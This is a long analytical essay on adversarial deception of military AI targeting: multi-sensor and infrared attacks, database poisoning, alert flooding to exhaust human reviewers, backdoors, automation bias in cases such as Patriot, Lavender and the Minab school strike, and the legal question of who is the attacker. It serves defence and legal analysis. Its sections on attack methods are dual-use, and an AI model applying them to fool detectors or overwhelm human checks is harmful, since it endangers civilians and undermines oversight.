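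Sometimes two reports come from a single observation. Suppose Sensor A's report reaches the map directly and also through an allied headquarters that has removed any mention of its source. Software that treats these as independent reports multiplies the odds by 90 twice and arrives at about 8 to 1, or 89 percent. The correct figure is still 8 percent, because the second report adds no new information. The 179 data sources that fed Central Command's version of Maven may therefore not all have been independent. The same problem can arise without software, as it did with the two informants at Azizabad.

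Sensors can also detect an object accurately while a shared target database misidentifies it. If a database still listed a building like the Minab school as part of a military compound, a satellite and a drone could both confirm that the building was there without showing who used it. A deceiver who got one false entry into the database could likewise direct several working sensors to the same civilian building. A second source helps only if it can show something different when the original claim is false, which another photograph of the roof usually can't.

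### RAND's case for fusion

Zhang and colleagues' RAND study treats sensor fusion as a further defence against attacks meant to hide targets. It imagines a deployer with optical images, radar images and intercepted communications. The study argues that a printed pattern that fools the camera would not fool the radar or the system that analyses communications, and that an enemy would find it much harder to fool all three at once.

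A second sensor could plausibly correct the error caused by a printed pattern, but the researchers didn't test a system that combines sensors. They acknowledge that a transmitter could add false information anywhere in a radar image and fool people as well as software, though the attacker would have to track the radar very accurately. If that false information matched a decoy on the ground, the radar would repeat the camera's error.

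The researchers warn against settling disagreements between sensors by a simple majority vote. Their example is an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. A situation that is unusual for one sensor's model can also be unusual for another's.

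The accident does not directly test voting because, as Zhang and colleagues interpret the official investigation, the car relied on individual detections as they appeared instead of fusing its sensors' reports. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, it changed its classification of the woman at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross its path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and investigators reported that this would have prevented the collision.

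Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar design for the military, in which the system would keep a running record of every object and match each new detection to that record, whatever label the detection carries. Although the car missed a real person rather than inventing a target, the record could expose false targets too. A vehicle that has driven the same bus route for three weeks is unlikely to be a launcher today, even if two sensors label it as one. A decoy set up last night would have no such history to reveal the error. The record could also preserve a mistake if the system gave an early false label too much weight.

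### Published attacks on several sensors

Research on self-driving cars had already begun to contradict Zhang and colleagues when they wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that a 3D-printed object could escape detection by systems that combined a camera with lidar. By 2024, according to Khan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues had used objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

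Fooling one sensor is sometimes enough to mislead a system that uses two. A single camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance. In a frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues described in 2022, false lidar points lie in the same direction as something the camera really sees, so the two sensors appear to agree even though the distance is wrong. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, the attack worked against all eight algorithms Hallyburton's team tested, including some that used both sensors. A system that checks only whether two detections overlap in the camera image could miss such an error.

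There is still little research on sensor fusion. Only 7 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed dealt with it, and some of those tested attacks on just one of the sensors. Khan and colleagues complain that researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend adding others without testing whether this would stop the attack.

Khan and colleagues also tried to create a false object. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and added a matching cluster of lidar points at the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, while a real car in the scene scored 0.43. The car was at a different distance, so the higher score doesn't mean that the false pedestrian was more convincing than a real one would be.

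This experiment comes closer to inducing a false positive than most work on fusion does, but it is weak evidence. The researchers present one representative scene, and they edited the recordings instead of deceiving real sensors. They list several physical effects, including haze and sunlight, that could make a real attempt fail. They also don't report how the detector responded to the false picture alone or the false lidar points alone, so it is unclear how much fusion contributed to the result. The experiment does illustrate that a system has little basis for rejecting a false object when all the sensor data match a real one.

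#### When one sensor dominates

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five published models that combine a camera with radar, disturbing one sensor at a time. Strongly blurring the camera's pictures cut one model's detection score from 0.363 to 0.272 and another's from 0.473 to 0.353, about 25 percent each. Adding half as many false radar points as real ones cut the same models' scores by only about 2 and 7 percent.

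The reason is that these models rely mostly on the camera. They typically use the image to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match. This protects them against false radar echoes, but it also means that the radar can do little to correct the camera's errors. An attacker would therefore do better to target the camera. The experiment doesn't show how often that would create a false target, because the researchers tried to lower overall performance rather than make the models detect a particular object.

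Zhou and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a way to make the sensors check each other. The system would compare the distances they measure:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r)

Here d_c and d_r are the distances measured by the camera and the radar, and σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Suppose the camera puts a vehicle at 60 metres, give or take 5, and the radar puts it at 63, give or take 1. The difference of 3 divided by the total uncertainty of 6 is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If the radar instead measured 90 metres, the result would be 5, and at least one of the sensors would probably be wrong.

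The formula doesn't show which sensor is under attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's data with a prediction from the preceding moments, since the attacked sensor's data may differ more from the prediction. A car has to resolve the disagreement quickly because it is moving. A deployer can often wait, unless it fears that a real launcher is about to fire. An enemy could exploit this caution by making the sensors disagree about its real launchers.

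#### Visible and infrared cameras

Attacks on paired visible and infrared cameras are more relevant to surveillance drones. *CDUPatch* (2025) presents a single pattern that misleads detectors for both kinds of image, and its tests include drone pictures of vehicles. A trained model predicts how the pattern's colours will appear in infrared, so the search for an effective pattern can take both cameras into account. The two images are therefore not automatically independent evidence, even though one records reflected light and the other mostly heat.

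*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on the fusion step. Fusion models rely on the visible and infrared evidence for an object lining up, and the attack shifts the infrared evidence out of alignment. This mismatch could help hide a vehicle from a system that requires the two to agree. Creating a false target for such a system is harder, because both images must show a believable vehicle in the same place.

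Most of this research uses cars or nearby cameras, with all the sensors observing at almost the same time. Military sensors may pass hours apart and look from different directions, which makes a false signal harder to maintain, although a decoy can stay in place between passes.

### Checking a report against its surroundings

A deployer with only one sensor can still look for other evidence in the same picture. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a check that relies on objects usually appearing in familiar surroundings. For example, a stop sign tends to stand near a crossing or a street name, so a speed-limit sign in that setting is suspicious.

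One program checks an object detector's labels against the rest of the picture. It relates each part of the picture to the other parts and to the whole scene, and uses these relations to build a profile of the object and its surroundings. For each label, a separate network has learned to compress and reconstruct normal profiles. If the detector reports an aeroplane, the program gives the profile to the aeroplane network. A profile unlike those of real aeroplanes produces a large reconstruction error, and the program flags the report.

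The researchers tested the check on attacks that made a detector see an object in an empty part of a picture. On two large collections of photographs, the check rated an altered area as more suspicious than a normal one 87 and 89 percent of the time for faint digital changes, and 97 and 99 percent of the time for patterns that imitated stickers. The researchers added those patterns digitally too, so printing and lighting didn't affect the results.

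A separate test used 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had mislabelled. The check caught 54 percent of them when set to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of normal areas, and 74 percent when set to wrongly flag 1 percent. If it worked as well on the 32 altered vehicles that fooled both sensors, the 1 percent setting would catch about 24 of them. Precision would rise from 20 to about 46 percent, and the check would wrongly reject almost no real launchers.

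The context check would probably do worse than that. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker alters only one object or area in a scene. If an attacker altered a whole row of lorries, each false launcher could make the others more believable. Their attacks were also designed to beat the detector, not the context check. The check generally worked better in pictures with many objects, and a lone vehicle in a desert has few neighbours to compare it with.

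Military targets are also less predictable than stop signs. If a crew hides a real launcher under a motorway bridge, a strict check might reject it because launchers don't normally belong there. A dummy launcher in a forest clearing, next to the kind of trucks that usually accompany real ones, would look normal.

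## When human review catches an induced error, and when it does not

A person can recognise a toy turtle even when a model labels it a rifle. This suggests that having someone check every report before anyone fires is a simple defence against adversarial inputs. A guard watching the sentry gun's camera in Kwik's story might have noticed that the villagers were carrying toys and switched the gun off.

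To catch an induced error, a reviewer has to see the object itself, not just a symbol or label for it, in a picture with enough detail. The reviewer also needs enough time and has to be willing to overrule the machine. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether this concern applies to a particular strike depends largely on which of the four conditions above were met.

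### What the reviewer can see

In the 1950s John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, measured how much detail people need to make out a military object. His *Analysis of Image Forming Systems* (1958) expressed the answer in pairs of dark and light lines across the object's narrow side. Observers needed about 4 pairs to recognise the general type of vehicle half the time, and about 6.4 to identify the particular model. A pair of lines takes up at least two pixels, so these figures correspond to roughly 8 and 13 pixels.

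A lorry 2.5 metres wide is about 8 pixels across in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. An analyst could therefore recognise it as a lorry about half the time, but would probably struggle to tell a launcher from a lorry of the same size with a long load. A turtle figurine 10 centimetres wide would be about as many pixels across only if each pixel covered about a centimetre, which would require a nearby camera.

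Even a sharp picture helps only with some kinds of deception:

| Situation | What the reviewer sees | Does more time with the same data help? | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered object that looks ordinary to people | A bag, poster or toy | Yes, if the picture is sharp enough | A closer picture |
| A decoy that fools people too | A launcher | Very little | The object's history, or whether it ever moves |
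| A false radio or location signal | A symbol on a map | Very little | A view of the place, or evidence of who holds the phone |
| A flood of alerts | Any of these, briefly | Yes, but the reviewer has none to spare | More reviewers or fewer reports |

Human reviewers are best at catching errors caused by an altered object, because the pattern on it exploits a weakness in the model that people mostly don't share. But the label on the screen can still influence them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that had fooled a model and asked them to choose between possible labels. Most people chose the model's label more often than chance would predict. The choice was limited to the labels provided, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would mistake a turtle for a rifle unprompted. But an analyst looking at a blurred shape in a box marked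 "rifle" is in a somewhat similar position to the participants, because the screen already suggests a label.

Armies built dummy tanks to fool human observers long before software could identify targets, and an analyst who looks longer at a good dummy may only become more confident that it is real. Suppose reviewers approve every real launcher that Sensor A reports and reject nine in ten of its accidental false reports. They approve about 19 of the 109 reports, and precision rises from 8 to about 47 percent. The deceiver then alters 50 vehicles, and Sensor A reports 40 of them. If the alteration doesn't affect people, the reviewers also reject nine in ten of those 40, and precision after review is about 39 percent. If the 40 are decoys and the reviewers reject only one in ten, precision is about 16 percent. A deployer that had measured its reviewers' performance only on accidental errors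 would not expect precision to fall that far.

### Signals that nobody can check by eye

The crew of an air defence battery usually sees a symbol that software has drawn from radar data, not the aircraft itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews twice shot down friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery hit a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident inquiry, published in 2004, Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad, and the aircraft's descent met them. Its identification transponder failed to answer the battery's query, probably because of a fault. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide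 whether to fire. The inquiry found that the Army had trained them to recognise general kinds of threat but not false alarms. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes an officer who saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile and ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness. She hadn't ordered it to fire, but the battery was in an automatic mode and launched. A person was formally in charge but did not make the decision to fire.

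In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot crews faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or about 4,500 for each missile. Missiles were therefore even rarer than launchers are in the Sensor A example, and a very small error rate could still produce a fatal mistake.

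The Tornado case involved no deception, but it shows how little a deceiver might need to do. The silent transponder seemed to confirm the computer's label, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also be silent. More time would have helped the Patriot crew by bringing in new radar data, but it would not help a reviewer who has only a phone's position.

### How a flood of reports uses up the time

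Suppose one reviewer has 240 minutes to check Sensor A's reports. With the usual 109 reports, the reviewer can spend about 2.2 minutes on each. The altered vehicles raise the total to 148, which leaves about 1.6 minutes per report.

If a proper check takes a minute, losing 36 seconds makes no difference. But if it takes five minutes, the reviewer can finish only 48 reports, with or without the deception. If the reviewer takes reports in random order, those 48 would include about 4 of the 9 launchers Sensor A reported when there is no deception, and about 3 when there is. The deception then protects about one real launcher, even though the reviewer made no mistakes and nobody fired at a false target. A reviewer who instead tries to get through all 148 reports must check each one less thoroughly.

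Reviewing the detections with the highest confidence scores first would normally help, because real launchers should score higher than most lorries. It could make things worse against adversarial patterns, because these may give the altered vehicles scores high enough to put them at the top of the list.

Review workloads are hard to judge from outside. US forces had hit 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), or about 460 a day. If one person spent half an hour reviewing each target, the work would take about 29 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could manage, so the total doesn't prove that review was hasty. The real workload would be higher, though, because several specialists normally check each target, and they also have to check the ones they reject.

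### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own judgement or other evidence. It can lead people to act on incorrect output, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and some without. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, while those working without a computer noticed the same events 97 percent of the time. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, even though the other instruments contradicted it and they knew those instruments were reliable.

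The participants were students, not trained analysts deciding whether to kill someone. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer may not use good contrary evidence even when it is on the same screen.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After an initial answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their minds. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was said to be.

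The study gives some support to training reviewers thoroughly, since a short introduction to AI might move them from distrust to too much trust. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect among professional analysts could be quite different. The participants also answered before they received any advice, whereas a Maven analyst sees a detection already inside a yellow box and so has no earlier answer to compare with it.

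Rare errors are also easy to miss, even for reviewers who don't defer to the system. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures similar to X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. If this carries over to target review, a false target may be easier to hide in a list that is nearly always right, because the reviewers have got used to approving what is on it.

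#### Review times in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried review concerns Israel's Lavender database. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation in +972 Magazine. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check before a strike on a suspected junior militant was to make sure the target was a man.

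At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could check 720 reports in four hours. Spending longer on the same check would have helped little, because checking the target's sex could catch a woman the system had wrongly marked, but not a man with no connection to Hamas. One source also said that Palestinians constantly changed phones during the war, or gave them to friends or wives. The check would catch a wife who was using the phone, but not a male friend.

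According to the officers in Abraham's account, the army checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found about 90 percent of the labels correct. If so, the 10 percent error figure is the share of labels that were wrong, and precision was about 90 percent. The figure would still measure only whether army staff agreed that a man belonged to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. That requirement describes the rules, whereas the officers described what they did. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check how common the 20-second review was.

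### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a higher toll from Iranian state media of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. No account of the investigation so far mentions deliberate deception, but the case is relevant because a false report passed through a long chain of human review.

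The Pentagon began a full investigation in March and has not published its report. In October, sources said that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

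#### The outdated record

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base are part of one compound. Images from 2016 show a separate school entrance and a fence between the school and the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American record still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

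An intelligence analyst noticed the changes and entered remarks about them in a digital tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool had no link to the official US database for developing targets, and nobody passed the remarks on to commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the database. The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images.

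The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. A more automated replacement, called MARS, is years behind schedule. Outdated records were a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When tension with North Korea rose in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

#### The checks before the strike

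The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts that some Iranian records needed rechecking, according to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Senior commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so many fixed sites still had old records when the war began. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders' decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

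American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials examine the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, along with any new images and any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the attack, but that it is unclear whether it started vetting.

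The Pentagon also had teams that examined the risk to civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of them, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve it. These reviews were not mandatory, though officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

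Specialists including imagery analysts, lawyers and commanders normally examine a target before a strike. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, investigators found that staff were highly confident throughout that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. But agreement among reviewers means little when they all start from the same record. The New Indian Express concludes that one wrong assumption survived several stages of review, which fits the evidence better than the idea that no humans were involved.

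#### The dispute over AI

In March, Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake. A closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. His sources expected human reviewers to have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, but reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the record.

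Officials involved in the investigation later described a larger role for AI, telling the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected that. Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

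These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The record was wrong before it reached Maven, and no public evidence indicates that an image model mistook the school for a base or that software decided to attack it. The officials describe an error closer to that of the students who missed events when their computer gave no warning. Staff may have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that a person or a program had checked the record.

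CNN's account is harder to reconcile with this one. If the targeting platform displayed alerts and commanders overrode them, the main cause was haste, not trust in software. Both accounts could be true if the staff waiting for a warning used a different system from their commanders and never saw the alerts the commanders dismissed. The unpublished report may settle this, since the investigators examined computer logs as well as targeting records.

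### What the same gaps would offer a deceiver

At Minab, an entry that had once been correct stayed in the database for years after analysts had seen evidence against it. A false entry from a lying informant or a corrupt insider might last just as long. The informant or insider would need to deceive someone only once, perhaps long before the war, and each later reviewer would then treat the entry as established fact.

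The opening day could also have helped a deceiver, because commanders then had the most targets to approve and the least patience with alerts. Analysts were checking mobile targets first, so false information about a fixed site would have been especially likely to go unnoticed.

Checking public information would be more likely to prevent a strike on a working school than to prevent wasting a missile on an empty warehouse. A working school leaves traces that contradict a military label, such as business listings and playground markings, so a deceiver who wants a strike on civilians has to rely on nobody checking. An empty warehouse leaves few such traces.

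### Changes that would help

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They should help with old records, but they could also strengthen the expectation that misled staff before. Reviewers need to know which checks the software has and hasn't run on a target, because otherwise they may take the absence of a warning as approval.

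A stronger remedy for outdated records than an alert, which commanders at the start of the war could set aside, would be to block a nomination when nobody has verified the site recently. Commanders would then have to either obtain a new image or record who decided to proceed without one. A block would also shorten the target list on the first day, and the North Korean update suggests that clearing a large backlog could take a year or more.

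If the databases had been linked, the analyst's 2019 remarks would have reached the people who chose targets. Some targeting experts also want software to compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. A remark or anomaly found this way should prompt a check but not remove the target automatically, because an enemy could then protect a real base by planting a false remark or adding a fake school to a public map.

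For detections in images, a reviewer could write down what the picture shows before seeing the model's label, an order similar to the one in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. This would at least reveal when the reviewer and the model disagree. It would probably work well against a patterned shopping bag but poorly against a good decoy. For a decoy or a phone signal, the reviewer needs the authority to ask for a different kind of evidence and to hold the strike until it arrives.

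When there are too many alerts to review, reviewers need a rule for the reports nobody reaches. If those reports lapse, the deceiver can protect real launchers by adding false ones, but can't get a strike approved just by exhausting the reviewers. If the reports are approved automatically, the deceiver can do both. A Patriot crew facing a real missile can't always risk letting a report lapse, which is one reason human review is weakest in air defence.

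Most fixed targets don't impose that kind of deadline. According to The Free Press Journal, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from haste in an emergency, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The compound at Minab had been in the database for years. The United States could have required vetting for every target of that kind and postponed strikes on any it had no time to check.

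## Who is the attacker when a weapon is deceived into firing

After Alpha's sentry guns shot the villagers carrying Beta's figurines, each side could blame the other, because Beta never touched the guns and Alpha never wanted them to fire at people coming home from a market. The law of armed conflict places its strictest duties on the attacker, who must check the target, weigh the likely harm to civilians and hold fire if that harm would be excessive. Kwik warns that if it is unclear which side is the attacker, both sides might fail to carry out these duties.

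He finds no binding rule written for attacks on AI models. Lawyers therefore have to apply general rules, and they reach different answers.

### The rules on attacks

Most of the relevant rules for wars between states are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A soldier who returns fire is therefore attacking too, whichever side started the war. The main duties are these:

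- Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52): the parties may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.
- Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57): nobody may launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions in attack (Article 57): the attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.
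- Precautions against the effects of attacks (Article 58): each party must do what it feasibly can to protect civilians under its own control.
- Doubt (Articles 50 and 52): in case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a home, school or place of worship is not in military use.

Article 57 also contains a wider duty to take constant care to spare civilians in every military operation. A deceiver has this duty even if its deception is not an attack.

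Customary law binds even states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts distinction, proportionality and both kinds of precautions among these rules. The presumptions in cases of doubt are less settled. The US Defense Department used to deny that customary law contained them, but since a 2023 revision of its law of war manual, American commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

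A detector's score can hide the doubt these presumptions are meant to address. An altered lorry may score 0.98, so the operator sees no sign of uncertainty. But a commander who knows that only 8 percent of a sensor's reports are correct, as with Sensor A, can hardly claim to have no doubt about an unconfirmed report.

### Four answers

#### Deception as a lawful ruse

On the ordinary view, the deployer is the attacker, because its weapon does the killing and a printed pattern harms nobody by itself. Article 37 also permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, as long as they break no other rule. Kwik compares the situation to a bomb that misses because of clever misdirection, which remains an attack by the side that dropped it. The deployer must still allow for foreseeable enemy tricks. If it releases badly poisoned weapons, it may be responsible for an indiscriminate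 attack, meaning one that does not distinguish between military targets and civilians.

The deceiver still has to respect distinction and take constant care, so it may not use a deception that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street. But the rule of proportionality applies only to attacks, so the deceiver would not have to weigh the civilian deaths it expects against the military advantage it hopes to gain.

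This view's weak point is the idea that a harmless object cannot be an attack. Computer code isn't violent either. But according to *Scenario 27*, an analysis of hijacked missiles published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lawyers widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. If code can be an attack because of its effects, perhaps a figurine can be too.

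#### Control and intent in the Oslo Manual

The Oslo Manual of 2020, in which a group of experts set out their view of the law on new military technologies, links responsibility to control. A person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. Most deceptions give the deceiver only partial influence. For such cases, Kwik finds three rules in the Manual's commentary:

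- A deceiver who knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon at a target, or a kind of target, of its own choice is responsible for the result.
- A deceiver who intends the weapon to strike civilians, or to strike indiscriminately, is also responsible.
- A deceiver who merely foresees that the weapon's strikes will become indiscriminate may breach its duty of care, but the deployer remains the attacker.

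The experts thought it might be impossible to hold either side responsible if both were fighting for control of a weapon when it crashed.

Under these rules, two deceivers who do the same thing can have different legal positions because one wanted the harm and the other only foresaw it. Kwik says this reasoning is common in criminal law but may seem peculiar for deciding who is attacking. The rules also concern hackers, and the Manual doesn't define hacking, so they may not cover a figurine that a gun's camera picks up like any other object.

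#### Boothby's parry

Someone who jams a missile to make it miss a tank may not care where it lands. Boothby (2018), in *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies*, calls this kind of countermeasure a parry, because it turns violence away from its intended object. Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues that the side that fired the missile remains the attacker, because the person who parries is not trying to use it as a weapon of their own. This reasoning does not cover someone who effectively decides what the missile will hit.

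*When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) offers preliminary comments on this question. It describes a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to cause harm. If the state merely deflects the weapon without directing it at another target, that is difficult to call an attack. Between these extremes, according to the paper, it will probably be hard to tell the attacker from the victim.

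#### Kwik's test of foreseeable harm

Kwik also starts from violent effects, but a test based only on effects would make people responsible for harm they could not have expected. He therefore treats a deception as an attack if the deceiver intends harm or can reasonably foresee it. The harm may be to the deployer's forces or to civilians, and the deceiver doesn't have to know which.

His test treats more deceivers as attackers than the Oslo Manual does, for a practical reason. People often can't see an adversarial pattern, so even a careful deployer may be unable to prevent the error. If the deployer alone had the attacker's duties, the deceiver would have much weaker duties to prevent the deaths, despite being the one party that could.

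His view that a deceiver can be an attacker without wanting to hurt anyone has some support. CCDCOE concludes that knowingly launching an act with violent effects is enough to count as an attack. It does not require a motive to cause harm, partly because a party could otherwise excuse a violent act by claiming another motive. A judge at the International Criminal Court took a similar position in a 2021 separate opinion in the Ntaganda case.

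### The four answers in practice

The table shows which side would have the attacker's duties in four cases. The columns for the Oslo Manual and Boothby extend their general rules to these cases.

| Case | Lawful ruse | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market figurines | Deployer | Deceiver | Probably the deceiver | Deceiver |
| Apartment block with a pattern meant to waste missiles | Deployer | Unclear | Unclear | Deceiver, if harm is foreseeable |
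| Poisoned model used months later | Deployer | Deployer, unless the deceiver intended the harm | Deployer | Usually the deployer |
| Induced fratricide | Deployer | Deceiver | Probably the deceiver | Deceiver |

The figurines are the easiest case. Kwik concludes in his Lieber Institute article that handing them out was itself an attack, which Beta carried out through Alpha's guns. It violated the ban on attacking civilians in Article 51, and those responsible could perhaps be prosecuted for a war crime. Boothby's parry doesn't apply, because Beta did not deflect a shot that was already on its way. The guns fired only because the villagers were carrying the figurines, and Beta had chosen who would carry them. Even on the ordinary view, Beta's trick was unlawful because it broke the rule of distinction, but it would be harder to convict anyone of attacking civilians if the attack was legally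 Alpha's.

The answers differ most for the apartment block. A deceiver who hangs a pattern on a particular building has arguably chosen the target, and would then be responsible under the Oslo Manual's first rule. But Kwik compares deceptions meant to waste fire with the rules on indiscriminate strikes, under which a deceiver who only foresees the harm does not become the attacker. For Boothby, drawing a missile away from a tank looks like a parry, but the pattern also gives the missile a new target. Kwik's test gives a clearer result. The same pattern in an empty field would raise little concern, but if people live in the block, the deceiver can foresee their deaths and must weigh them against the military advantage and take all feasible steps to reduce them.

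Kwik imagines a deceiver who poisons a model to raise its confidence scores, which makes the system more likely to fire. The deployer won't use the system until the following month, at a place it chooses. Kwik considers the harm too uncertain to be foreseeable, because the deceiver can't estimate civilian deaths in operations it knows nothing about. The delay also gives the deployer time to find the fault. The deceiver may still have broken its duty of constant care. A backdoor is different because the deceiver can choose when to trigger it, even years after planting it. Kwik thinks backdoors are the deceptions most likely to qualify as attacks.

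In the fratricide case, treating the deceiver as the attacker does not make the deception unlawful, because the deceiver may lawfully target the deployer's soldiers and tanks. But as the attacker, it has duties to any civilians nearby. Kwik suggests, for example, that it should wait to trigger the error until few civilians are around. If it expects excessive civilian harm and goes ahead, it launches an indiscriminate attack and may commit a war crime. On the ordinary view, the deceiver would not have to weigh the expected civilian harm, although it would have to if it fired its own missile at the same tank.

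### When the victims are the deceiver's own civilians

Kwik's test doesn't depend on who controls the apartment block, but the definition of attack in Article 49 may, because it covers violence "against the adversary". A deceiver defending its own city will probably put its false targets in that city.

CCDCOE considers a state that hacks an incoming missile and steers it into a neighbourhood on its own territory so that it can accuse the enemy of a war crime. CCDCOE concludes that this is not an attack, even though it is deliberate, because the victims are under the state's own control. It does, however, clearly violate their right to life under human rights law. In *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), Van Benthem argues that sending a missile back at the enemy is an attack, while the danger to people under the state's own control should be analysed under both humanitarian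 and human rights law.

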